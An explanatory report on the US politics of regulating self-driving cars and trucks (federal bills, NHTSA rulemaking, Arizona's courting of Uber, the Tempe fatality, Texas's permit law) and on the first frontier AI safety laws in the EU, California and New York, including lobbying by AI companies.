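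The new bill keeps the limit of 2,500 exempt vehicles because its other provisions would make that limit much less important. It would bar federal standards from requiring manual controls in vehicles built only to drive themselves, as long as passengers could order the vehicle to stop safely and then get out. A company could then build any number of such cars without brake pedals and without an exemption. The bill also has no weight limit, so it would cover trucks.

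Companies' arguments for a national law are stronger in some ways than they were in 2018 and weaker in others. Companies can now point to services that carry the public every day, but those services grew without a national law, which makes it harder to claim that the industry needs one. Opponents can also cite new problems with the services. By July 2026, San Francisco was taking its complaints about Waymo to Washington, after traffic jams on 4 July and malfunctions during a power cut (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*). Markey, who helped to block AV START, has criticised companies for saying too little about the staff who assist their cars remotely, some of whom work abroad.

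### Trucks get further

Trucks, which the sponsors left out in 2017 to win support, did better in Congress than cars in 2026. On 22 May the House transportation committee voted 62 to 2 for the BUILD America 250 Act, a $580 billion bill to fund roads and public transport that includes the first federal framework for driverless trucks. According to *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026), the bill would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a standard requiring manufacturers to show, in a safety case, that their trucks are at least as safe as those with human drivers. H.R. 7390 requires only that the risk not be "unreasonable".

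The truck measure also does more for workers. A human would have to be on board when a vehicle carried hazardous materials or mainly children. Remote drivers would need proper licences and would have to work in the United States. The time they spent monitoring a truck would count towards the legal limit on driving hours. A committee that included unions, companies, police and safety advocates would recommend further rules.

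Preemption was also less contentious for commercial vehicles. Federal law already displaces many state rules on their safety, and the bill would confirm that this applies to driverless ones. States would therefore lose less authority than under the bills on cars.

The 62 to 2 vote is weak evidence that members agreed about driverless trucks, since the bill also funded roads in every district. Some safety advocates dislike the provisions. Wilson (2026), in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*, says the bill would weaken truck safety standards and open the way for untested vehicles.

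Supporters of H.R. 7390 hoped to add it to the same package. The committee responsible for car safety approved other vehicle legislation without major self-driving provisions, and in June it had still not reached bipartisan agreement on Latta's bill. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the roads bill the perfect opportunity for self-driving legislation, while Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, said Congress should address the subject separately.

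Neither measure had become law by early December. Congress extended existing transport funding only until 11 December (Wilson, 2026, *What You Missed in the Transportation Reauthorization This Summer*). Democrats won the House in November, and Rick Larsen, who is likely to chair the transportation committee, has said he will not start the roads bill from scratch. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in January will lapse, and sponsors would have to reintroduce them. The truck provisions, however, have a better chance of returning largely intact.

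A bill to ban internet-connected Chinese vehicles was moving faster than self-driving legislation. Its Senate co-sponsor told reporters that it was due for a vote in the second week of December (Claims Journal, *Bill to Ban Chinese Cars Headed for Vote Next Week, Moreno Says*, 2026). The ban would shield American companies from foreign rivals without requiring California or New York to give up their rules on driverless cars.

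### What the regulator did instead

NHTSA can do part of what the companies want without Congress. In June 2026 it proposed to stop requiring brake pedals in vehicles that a human will never drive. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, said braking performance requirements would stay the same. He also wants to remove or change rules on mirrors and some indirect references to steering wheels. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the change would help Tesla, which plans to run its Cybercab without manual controls. Waymo needs it less for its existing cars, which have steering wheels and pedals.

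Morrison also plans standards for how automated vehicles behave on the road, with tests to measure their performance. The plan followed several failures by Waymo's cars. The company had recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended its freeway service after its cars drove through construction zones at speed, and its cars had repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. Morrison said a manufacturer should be able to "know with certainty" whether a vehicle meets the requirements, a certainty that a safety case can't provide.

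If NHTSA finishes such a standard, it will displace differing state rules without a vote in Congress. The five senators pointed out in 2018 that new federal standards would have "their own preemptive effect". Companies would get the same rules nationwide, but only after the public had a federal rule to replace the state ones.

Morrison hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. By July 2026, NHTSA had proposed its rule on brake pedals but was still preparing to ask for comments on driving behaviour.

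## Who shaped the first laws on frontier AI models?

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI models, and the first binding rules came from the European Union, California and New York. Both state legislatures passed strict bills, but the final laws were milder. California's governor vetoed the strict bill there, and New York's governor signed the New York bill only after legislators agreed to rewrite it.

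Legislators could start from what companies were already doing. In 2023 Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, a plan that sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and requires more safeguards if a model crosses one. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks. But each company chose its own thresholds, and no AI law stopped a company from changing or ignoring its framework.

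### The European Union's two tiers

In 2021, the European Commission's first draft of the AI Act regulated uses of AI such as hiring and credit scoring, but had no separate duties for general-purpose models. In 2022, OpenAI argued to EU officials that its general-purpose models were not high-risk in themselves. After ChatGPT's release that November, the European Parliament voted to put duties on the models as well.

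In November 2023, weeks before negotiators were due to finish, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for models. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, at first without penalties. France and Germany each had a young national company to protect. Mistral had started in Paris that spring, with former French digital minister Cédric O among its advisers, and Aleph Alpha was based in Heidelberg. Both companies wanted the law to regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying models. As entrants, they had good reason to fear compliance costs that Google could easily absorb. Unlike American companies, they could also argue that strict rules would leave Europe dependent on American AI.

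The compromise of December 2023 kept binding duties but split models into two tiers. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, explain it to the businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

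Under the EU AI Act, a model falls into the upper tier by default if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), which studied the Act as a precedent, noted that regulators may also consider other evidence, such as whether a model has 10,000 registered business users, and that a scientific panel can alert them to a dangerous model below the threshold. Mistral's published models were far below 10^25 at the time. France and Germany did not get self-regulation, but the strictest duties fell first on large American developers.

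The Act leaves much of the detail to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary and gives a company a simpler way to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Aleph Alpha signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, but Meta must still comply with the Act.

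The safety chapter requires a company with an upper-tier model to write a safety framework and show it to the EU's AI Office, so developers that already had frameworks had a head start. That head start doesn't explain who signed, however, because Meta had published its own framework five months earlier and did not sign.

### SB 1047, the bill that California's governor vetoed

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to:

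- be able to shut down every copy of the model under their control;
- write a safety protocol, follow it and publish a redacted copy;
- take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harms, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing $500 million of damage;
- keep a model off the market if it posed an unreasonable risk of such harm;
- hire an independent auditor every year from 2026;
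- have a senior officer sign a yearly statement of compliance.

In *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, published by his office, Senator Scott Wiener called the bill a "light touch" that codified what the largest companies had already promised. The bill's safety protocol fit that description, but no company had promised to give an outside auditor its unredacted documents every year or to let a court decide whether it had taken reasonable care.

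Most of the largest companies opposed the bill. According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), Google, Meta and OpenAI were against it, while Anthropic and Musk gave it cautious support. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) quotes Google as saying the bill would make California "one of the world’s least favorable jurisdictions" for AI.

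OpenAI (2024) told Wiener that only the federal government had the expertise to deal with chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and that states should keep to subjects such as deepfakes and bias in hiring. Wiener replied that the company "doesn’t criticise a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024)). His reply was slightly unfair, because OpenAI did object to state agencies enforcing the safety protocols, though it asked for no amendments.

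Meta's main concern was open-source AI. It publishes the weights of its Llama models (the numbers that determine how a model responds), so anyone can copy and alter them, and Meta can't recall the copies. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes Meta's complaint about "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". The bill's final text limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controls. But the developer would still have had to consider what other people might turn its model into, which is much harder for a company that gives its weights away.

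Investors said they were defending start-ups. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with stakes in nearly 100 AI developers, argued that big companies have "armies of lawyers" for compliance work while start-ups must hire expensive outside counsel. NVCA (2024), the trade association for venture capitalists, also opposed the bill, as did more than 130 start-up founders in a letter with the incubator Y Combinator. Their argument resembles the earlier example of Small and Large, in which a fixed cost drives out the smaller company. If the bill had favoured big technology companies in this way, Google and Meta would have had a reason to support it. They probably expected to pay its costs without driving out many rivals, since most small companies were exempt.

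### What Anthropic asked for

In July 2024 Anthropic (2024) told legislators that it would support SB 1047 only if they changed it substantially. The bill then allowed the state to sue a developer whose safety protocol was inadequate, even if nobody had been hurt. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so officials might write the wrong ones into law. Its own framework was ambiguous in many places the first time the company applied it to a product.

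Anthropic proposed deterrence as an alternative. Each large developer would write and publish a plan, and the state would step in before a catastrophe only if the developer had no plan, failed to follow it, lied about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. If a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if somebody else had misused the model. This would have spared Anthropic a good deal of supervision but exposed it to potentially enormous claims.

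Wiener accepted part of this in August. His amendments removed the threat of perjury charges, changed the legal standard for safety and dropped a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). Pluribus News reported that companies would face civil penalties only after a harm or a threat to public safety. Russell Wald of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI said the changes seemed designed "to appease a couple of leading AI companies" and did little for academics and open-source developers.

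A week later, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill was halfway between the original and Anthropic's own version. It thought the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but was not certain. OpenAI sent its letter of opposition on the same day, so part of the industry still opposed the bill after the amendments.

The Assembly passed the bill 49 to 15, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not the model was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he appointed a group of experts to advise on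 next steps.

### SB 53, the law that passed

The experts reported in June 2025, and Wiener revised his new bill, SB 53, to follow many of their recommendations. It became law on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. If a developer makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. When it releases a model, it must summarise its assessment of catastrophic risks and explain how far outsiders took part in the assessment. It must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months.

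SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with certain weapons, carries out serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human supervision, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 sets no minimum safety standard. A company's framework must explain how it sets its danger thresholds and what it does when a model crosses one, but the company decides where the thresholds lie. It could comply with the law by adopting a weak framework and following it. Under SB 1047, a company with a weak protocol would still have had to take reasonable care.

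The Assembly committee listed the ways legislators had narrowed SB 53 "to address opposition concerns". They dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million. They also ended whistleblower protection for contractors, including outside specialists hired to test models for dangerous behaviour. Finally, they removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers, and barred cities and counties from regulating frontier models.

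Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 three weeks before Governor Newsom signed it. OpenAI had asked him in August to treat a company as compliant if it signed the EU's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. The law grants a small part of that request. California's Office of Emergency Services may accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's, but signing the EU code does not count as compliance.

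The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further. They wanted 60 days to correct violations before facing a penalty, more flexible incident reports and stronger protection for trade secrets.

Many of the requests that Anthropic had made unsuccessfully in 2024 appear in the law of 2025:

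| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 1047 as passed, 2024 | SB 53 as enacted, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Let companies decide what their safety plans contain | Plans had to meet a duty of reasonable care | Companies decide, within a list of topics |
| Create no new regulator | A new Board of Frontier Models | Existing state offices |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
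| Exclude contractors from the whistleblower rules | Broad protections remained | Contractors excluded |
| Drop checks on cloud computing customers | Checks remained | No checks |
| Exclude authorised national security work | No exclusion | Lawful federal activity excluded |
| Link liability for a catastrophe to the quality of the plan | Included | Not included |

This overlap doesn't prove that Anthropic's letter caused the changes, because other companies and trade groups wanted some of them too, and the governor's experts had favoured transparency. The last row matters most because Anthropic had called shared liability the core of its proposal. In August 2024 it warned that if the law required only transparency, companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and risk little more than public disapproval. SB 53 fines companies that break their own frameworks, which is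 a stronger incentive than disapproval, but it is weaker on liability than the law Anthropic had proposed a year earlier.

SB 53 turned much of what companies already did into a legal duty. The legislature found that major developers already published frameworks as "an industry best practice", though not always consistently. Anthropic told legislators that the bill would formalise what it and many competitors were doing, and that without it companies might cut back on safety and disclosure to compete. The law also added duties to the state, such as reporting serious incidents and regularly submitting summaries of the risks from internal models. A company that already had a framework therefore had to do more than before, though probably not much more.

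### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. It covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, and barred them from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The maximum fine was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. SB 1047 set fines at 10% and then 30% of a model's computing cost, which would have come to the same amounts for a model that cost $100 million.

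Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of 2025 to decide on New York's RAISE Act, and by then California's SB 53 offered an alternative. She opened negotiations with a text almost identical to SB 53, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that she threatened to veto the bill unless legislators accepted a replacement. New York governors often sign a bill on condition that legislators pass agreed changes afterwards. Hochul did this on 19 December 2025 and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

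Hochul's public reason for changing the bill was that it imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry, which conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. Clauses are harder to trace to particular companies in New York than in California, where Anthropic put its requests in writing. After Hochul signed the bill, OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed it and called for a federal law.

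The amendments replaced the computing-cost threshold with an annual revenue threshold of $500 million, as in California. They removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. They also let a developer explain in an incident report that it knows only part of what happened if somebody else has modified its model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). This change should help companies that publish their models' weights.

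The sponsors kept some duties that go beyond SB 53. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. New York also gives its Department of Financial Services, through a new office, broad power to write and enforce further rules. California's legislators had considered giving their attorney general a narrower version of this power but decided against it. New York's regulator can therefore tighten the rules without a new statute, although companies will have another official to lobby.

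### Who the thresholds catch

Legislators in both states had to decide which developers were large enough to regulate. Their decisions and the size of the fines changed between versions of the bills.

| Law or bill | Operations used in training | Financial test | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, upper tier | More than 10^25, by default | None | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
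| SB 1047 | More than 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | 10% of computing cost, then 30% |
| SB 53, large developers | More than 10^26 | Annual revenue above $500 million | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act as passed | More than 10^26 | Computing cost above $100 million | $10 million, then $30 million |
| RAISE Act as amended | More than 10^26 | Annual revenue above $500 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

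The figure of 10^26 came from President Biden's 2023 executive order, as Foley & Lardner point out. It remained in use after the order ended. The EU's number is ten times lower. Andreessen Horowitz cited an estimate that the computing power used to train AI models was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months, so the two numbers are closer than they look.

In April 2024, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and also those below that threshold that could be expected to perform as well. Legislators later dropped this performance test and added the $100 million minimum. The change gave small companies more certainty, but it would exempt a developer who found a cheaper way to build an equally dangerous model.

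The Chinese company DeepSeek soon showed that this was a real possibility. By its own account, it trained the models that made it famous with far fewer than 10^26 operations. The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53 lists DeepSeek's R1 as an example of a frontier model, but the bill's definition would not have covered it. The three trade groups also cited DeepSeek and argued that the law should regulate risky models whatever their developer's revenue. Newsom's experts had warned against revenue tests for similar reasons. But removing the revenue test would not have brought DeepSeek's model under the law, because it also fell below the computing threshold.

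Economic theory suggests a less generous interpretation of the trade groups' argument. Large companies that want to raise their rivals' costs should oppose exemptions for smaller ones, and these groups objected to such an exemption. But they also asked for lighter penalties and more time to comply, which would have reduced everyone's costs. They may simply have used whatever arguments were available against a bill they disliked.

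SB 1047 would have covered a model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Andreessen Horowitz feared that these thresholds would soon catch start-ups, since many had raised more than $100 million from investors, but raising that much is different from spending it on training one model. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that only the legislature could lower the $100 million minimum. Cheaper computing would also have taken some models out of the bill's scope. If the price of 10^26 operations had fallen from $100 million to $50 million, a company could have trained a model of that size without being covered.

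SB 53 has no minimum training cost, so as computing gets cheaper it will cover more developers. Developers with revenue of $500 million or less have lighter duties. They need no framework, but they must publish basic facts about each model, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and tell the truth about catastrophic risks. A start-up that adapts another company's model is covered only if it uses more than 10^26 operations itself.

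SB 53's main duties probably apply to fewer than ten companies currently. The obvious candidates are Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. A developer must count its affiliates' revenue toward the law's threshold, so a rich parent company can't avoid the duties by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary. But an independent company could spend a billion dollars on training and have only the lighter duties until its revenue passed the threshold. The original RAISE Act would have treated that company as a large developer.

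California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may become dangerous and that the state may then need another law. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend changes to SB 53's definitions each year, but only the legislature can make them. SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset the computing threshold itself.

### Rules that companies already met, or the strongest that could pass?

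On one reading, the leading developers got laws that required little more than they were already doing. Senator Scott Wiener said twice that he was codifying their voluntary commitments, and in 2025 his office added that this would create "a level playing field". Theory predicts that a company will welcome a rule it already meets, especially if the rule binds less careful competitors. Anthropic's support for SB 53 fits that prediction well.

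The other leading developers fit this pattern less well. Google, Meta and OpenAI fought SB 1047 even though parts of it resembled promises they had made, and trade groups were still objecting to SB 53 in the week before it passed. Most of the industry did not ask for these laws, and its clearest successes were getting duties removed, including the audits, the larger fines and the bans on releasing dangerous models. In Nevada, by contrast, Google sought the first self-driving law and then helped write the rules.

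The other reading is that legislators took the strongest duties they could get. Both legislatures voted for stronger duties than they eventually enacted, and in each case the governor was the obstacle. SB 53 had passed the Senate 37 to 0 before the September amendments, so a shortage of votes there doesn't explain why legislators weakened it. They needed Newsom's signature, and he had already vetoed an earlier bill.

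Newsom's stated objections to SB 1047 do not explain why he signed SB 53. He had criticised SB 1047 for covering only the largest models and for ignoring how people used them. SB 53 uses the same computing threshold, puts its main duties only on companies with high revenue, and also applies regardless of how people use the model. The biggest change was that SB 53 demanded less of developers. Newsom could also cite a report from his own experts, which he had lacked in 2024, so the companies' objections may not have been his only reason for treating the two bills differently.

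The two readings are compatible, because companies' opposition helped to determine what could pass. OpenAI's change of position shows how much the content of the laws mattered. In 2024 it told California to leave the regulation of frontier models to the federal government, but by 2026 it endorsed the template that California, New York and Illinois share. The template imposed much lighter duties than SB 1047, and OpenAI may also have concluded that a few similar state laws were better than many different ones.

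Illinois's law of July 2026 is some evidence that California's legislators could have insisted on stricter rules. It closely follows SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, but also requires independent audits. California had removed a similar requirement from SB 53 ten months earlier, although its audits would not have started until 2030.

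## Do jurisdictions that compete for an industry weaken their rules?

Opponents of strict rules often warn legislators that companies will go elsewhere. Google gave California similar warnings over driverless cars in 2012 and SB 1047 in 2024. If such warnings are right, a state or country that wants the industry may have to weaken its rules to get it.

### Three predictions

The best-known prediction is that competing jurisdictions will race to weaken their rules. Mallinson and colleagues describe American states as competitors for residents, businesses and tax revenue. State legislators often point to a neighbour with more attractive rules, usually because they fear losing people and companies to it. If each state undercuts the last, all may end up with weaker rules than any wanted.

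David Vogel's *Trading Up* (1995) describes the opposite result, in which rules get stricter, and calls it the California effect. Federal law let California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the country. Carmakers met those limits because California had too many customers to give up, and in 1990 Congress tightened the national limits towards California's. Anu Bradford later argued in *The Brussels Effect* (2020) that the European Union sets standards for much of the world in a similar way. This requires a large market, a government willing and able to enforce strict rules, customers who can't easily move out of its reach, and a product that is cheaper to make in one version than in several.

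Rules may also stay different across jurisdictions. Voters in one place may care more about safety than voters in another, and moving a company is expensive. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a forecast of this kind for AI by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, who expect largely fragmented rules worldwide with occasional agreement.

### An example with two states

The numbers in this example are invented. Two states, East and West, compete for a self-driving industry whose jobs are worth $200 million a year. If both have strict rules or both have loose rules, each gets $100 million. If one has looser rules, it gets $160 million and the other gets $40 million.

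Loose rules also make it more likely that a terrible accident will discredit the technology, which would cost each state $200 million wherever it happened. The yearly chance of such an accident is zero if both states are strict, 20% if one is loose and 40% if both are. The expected loss to each state is therefore zero, $40 million or $80 million. Subtracting it from the value of the jobs gives these results, in millions of dollars a year:

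| | East is strict | East is loose |
|---|---|---|
| **West is strict** | West 100, East 100 | West 0, East 120 |
| **West is loose** | West 120, East 0 | West 20, East 20 |

Suppose both states start with strict rules. West can raise its gain from 100 to 120 by loosening its rules, which leaves East with nothing. East then loosens too, because 20 is better than 0. Each state ends up with 20 when it could have had 100, and neither can fix this alone, since a state that tightened its rules by itself would fall to 0.

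If voters and courts punish a state that loosens its rules alone, at an expected cost of $30 million a year, its payoff falls from $120 million to $90 million. Neither state then gains by loosening first, so strict rules can last. But if both states already have loose rules, a state that tightens alone still drops from $20 million to zero. The same two states could therefore end up with either strict or loose rules, depending on where they started.

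The example assumes that companies move to wherever the rules are loosest and that loose rules cause more accidents. Either assumption could be wrong.

### Arizona invites Uber

In August 2015 Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, signed an executive order supporting self-driving tests. DeArman's *The Wild, Wild West* lists its four conditions. The developer had to choose or authorise the person operating the vehicle, who needed an American driving licence and had to be able to direct the vehicle if necessary. The owner also had to prove that it could pay for damage. Companies did not have to apply for permission, and the operator did not have to be inside the car.

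Ducey's order also set up an oversight committee. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, federal investigators later learned that neither the committee nor the state's transportation and public safety departments had collected any information from companies to monitor the safety of their tests.

Arizona's chance came in December 2016, when Uber put self-driving cars on San Francisco streets without a California testing permit. The permit cost $150, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Uber Halts San Francisco Driverless Cars As DMV Revokes Test Fleet Registration*. Unlike the twenty other manufacturers then testing in California, Uber had not applied for a permit, according to The Drive's *California DMV Revokes Registrations for Autonomous Uber Fleet*. Uber argued that its cars did not count as autonomous under state law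 because they needed an operator in the driver's seat. It also warned that it was prepared to take the cars somewhere with friendlier rules, KQED reported.

After a week, California's DMV revoked the registrations of all 16 of Uber's cars. Uber could have applied for the permit and resumed testing, but it sent the cars to Arizona. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, announced, "California may not want you, but we do." In its *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016), the Arizona Department of Transportation advertised that the state required no special permits and said it hoped more companies would come.

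The $150 fee was too small to explain the move, but Uber may have wanted to avoid the publicity from California's reports on crashes and takeovers, or to avoid accepting that the rules applied to it. It soon returned to California, and by March 2018 San Francisco was again one of its five test locations.

### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents, found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software never classified her as a pedestrian, labelling her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. Uber had not designed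 it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. To avoid sudden braking after false alarms, Uber had programmed it to wait one second before acting, and relied on the operator to take over, but she was looking at her phone. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own automatic braking in case the two sets of radar interfered with each other. A few months earlier it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which allowed it to run more cars.

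The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It said Uber's inadequate safety culture contributed, as did Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the Arizona transportation department's "insufficient oversight".

It is unclear whether California's rules would have saved her. They required trained operators who actively monitored the car, but Uber already trained its operators and banned them from using phones. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to apply for permission with a plan for dealing with inattentive operators, and that it have experts review the plan. A reviewer might well have asked why Uber had removed the second person from the car. But the NTSB also noted that no comprehensive study had measured whether any state's rules made testing safer, so the example's assumption that loose rules cause accidents is plausible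 but unproven.

Uber stopped its road tests everywhere the next day. Eight days after the crash, Ducey suspended Uber's permission to test in Arizona, calling the death "an unquestionable failure" to put public safety first. Other companies kept testing, and in December Waymo launched a ride service around Phoenix. DeArman found no clear reason for treating Waymo differently and doubted that safety was the only one. The crash is an obvious reason to single out Uber, but it doesn't explain why Ducey kept the same rules, which twenty months later still allowed another company to test in Arizona exactly as Uber had.

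Ducey had updated the rules 17 days before Herzberg died. His new order required companies that tested with nobody in the car to submit a written statement, but the state had no procedure for checking it. Uber had an operator in each car, so it filed nothing. The Arizona Department of Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating in the State of Arizona* records that the legislature wrote much of the order into law in 2021.

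The crash also hurt people and companies that had nothing to do with it, as in the example of East and West. It strengthened the case for delaying the AV START Act in the Senate. A year later, a national survey by the motoring organisation AAA found that 71% of Americans were afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car, more than the year before. In Arizona, people threw rocks at Waymo's vans, and one man who waved a revolver at a Waymo car told police he despised driverless cars and mentioned the killing of Herzberg. Arizona's government, however, lost one company's tests and kept the rest of the industry, a much smaller punishment than the one that kept the rules strict in the example.

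Pennsylvania did respond with tighter rules. Uber had been testing in Pittsburgh without any state guidance. A task force published guidance in July 2018, and members told the NTSB that the crash had significantly influenced it. For tests above 25 miles an hour, the guidance called for either a second person in the front of the car or extra training for a single operator. Pennsylvania's permit was voluntary, but all six companies that tested there applied, and the state asked each for more information before approving it. Officials thought that companies wanted the permit as a stamp of approval, which is a reason for an industry to welcome some rules.

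### What happened in California and Texas

California kept requiring permits for self-driving cars and did not lose the industry. By January 2019, it had approved 62 permits for testing with an operator in the car. Bloomberg estimates that Waymo keeps more than 1,200 robotaxis in San Francisco and 900 in Los Angeles, compared with 500 in Phoenix and 300 in Austin (cited in Herger 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026 (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

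Arizona did get a head start. Waymo opened its service in Phoenix before California had approved any public service, and more than a year after receiving California's first permit for driverless tests, Waymo had not yet used it. Strict rules may therefore have delayed the industry in California without driving it out. They probably did not attract it either, since many of the engineers were already there and San Francisco and Los Angeles have many people who will pay for a ride.

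Texas began with much lighter rules and added to them in 2025. Before then, the state required driverless vehicles to carry a recording device, comply with federal law, have registration and insurance, and be able to obey traffic law, and it barred its agencies from imposing any other regulation on how the vehicles operated.

The new law, SB 2807, requires a company to get state authorisation before it carries passengers or goods commercially without a human driver. The company must also give the state a plan for how police and other emergency crews should deal with its vehicles. The governor signed the law at about the time Tesla launched its robotaxis in Austin, according to Engadget's *Texas will require permits for self-driving cars starting in September*. The state began to enforce the requirement on 28 May 2026.

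Texas's authorisation for automated vehicles is lenient. According to Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, companies sign a statement about their own vehicles, pay no fee and never need to renew the authorisation. The department must approve any complete application, whereas California's DMV can ask for more evidence first. Before Texas can suspend a company for unsafe driving, it must find that a vehicle has caused serious injury or is likely to, and then give the company time to fix the problem. If a company appeals and the state fails to hold a hearing within 60 days, the authorisation is automatically restored.

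Even so, a race to weaker rules would not have produced this law. The official analysis by the Texas Senate Research Center does not make the reason for it clear. Its statement of purpose covers only safety equipment on trucks and whether fitting it turns independent contractors into employees. Texas may have acted because a state has less to fear from companies threatening to leave once they have bought depots and found customers there. Callander's theory predicts instead that rules become harder to pass as an industry grows, but a law this mild is weak evidence against it.

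One immediate benefit of the law was the first official count of robotaxis in the state, which Bloomberg's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026) reported on the day enforcement began. Waymo had 577 and Tesla had 42.

### Did loose rules attract the tests?

Mallinson and colleagues found wide variation in the autonomous vehicle laws that states passed between 2010 and 2023, whereas a race to the bottom should have made those laws more alike. They sorted the laws into six subjects: commercial use, insurance and liability, licensing and registration, operators, testing, and privacy. California had laws on all six. Florida, Michigan and Nevada had laws on five, Arizona and Texas on three, and ten states on none. Only five states had addressed the privacy of the data that vehicles collect.

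These counts don't measure how strict the laws are. One of Florida's laws let the operators of autonomous vehicles use their phones, while several of California's imposed new duties. The study does describe north-eastern states as more cautious and southern ones as more permissive. Lasting differences between states fit this record better than a race toward either looser or stricter rules.

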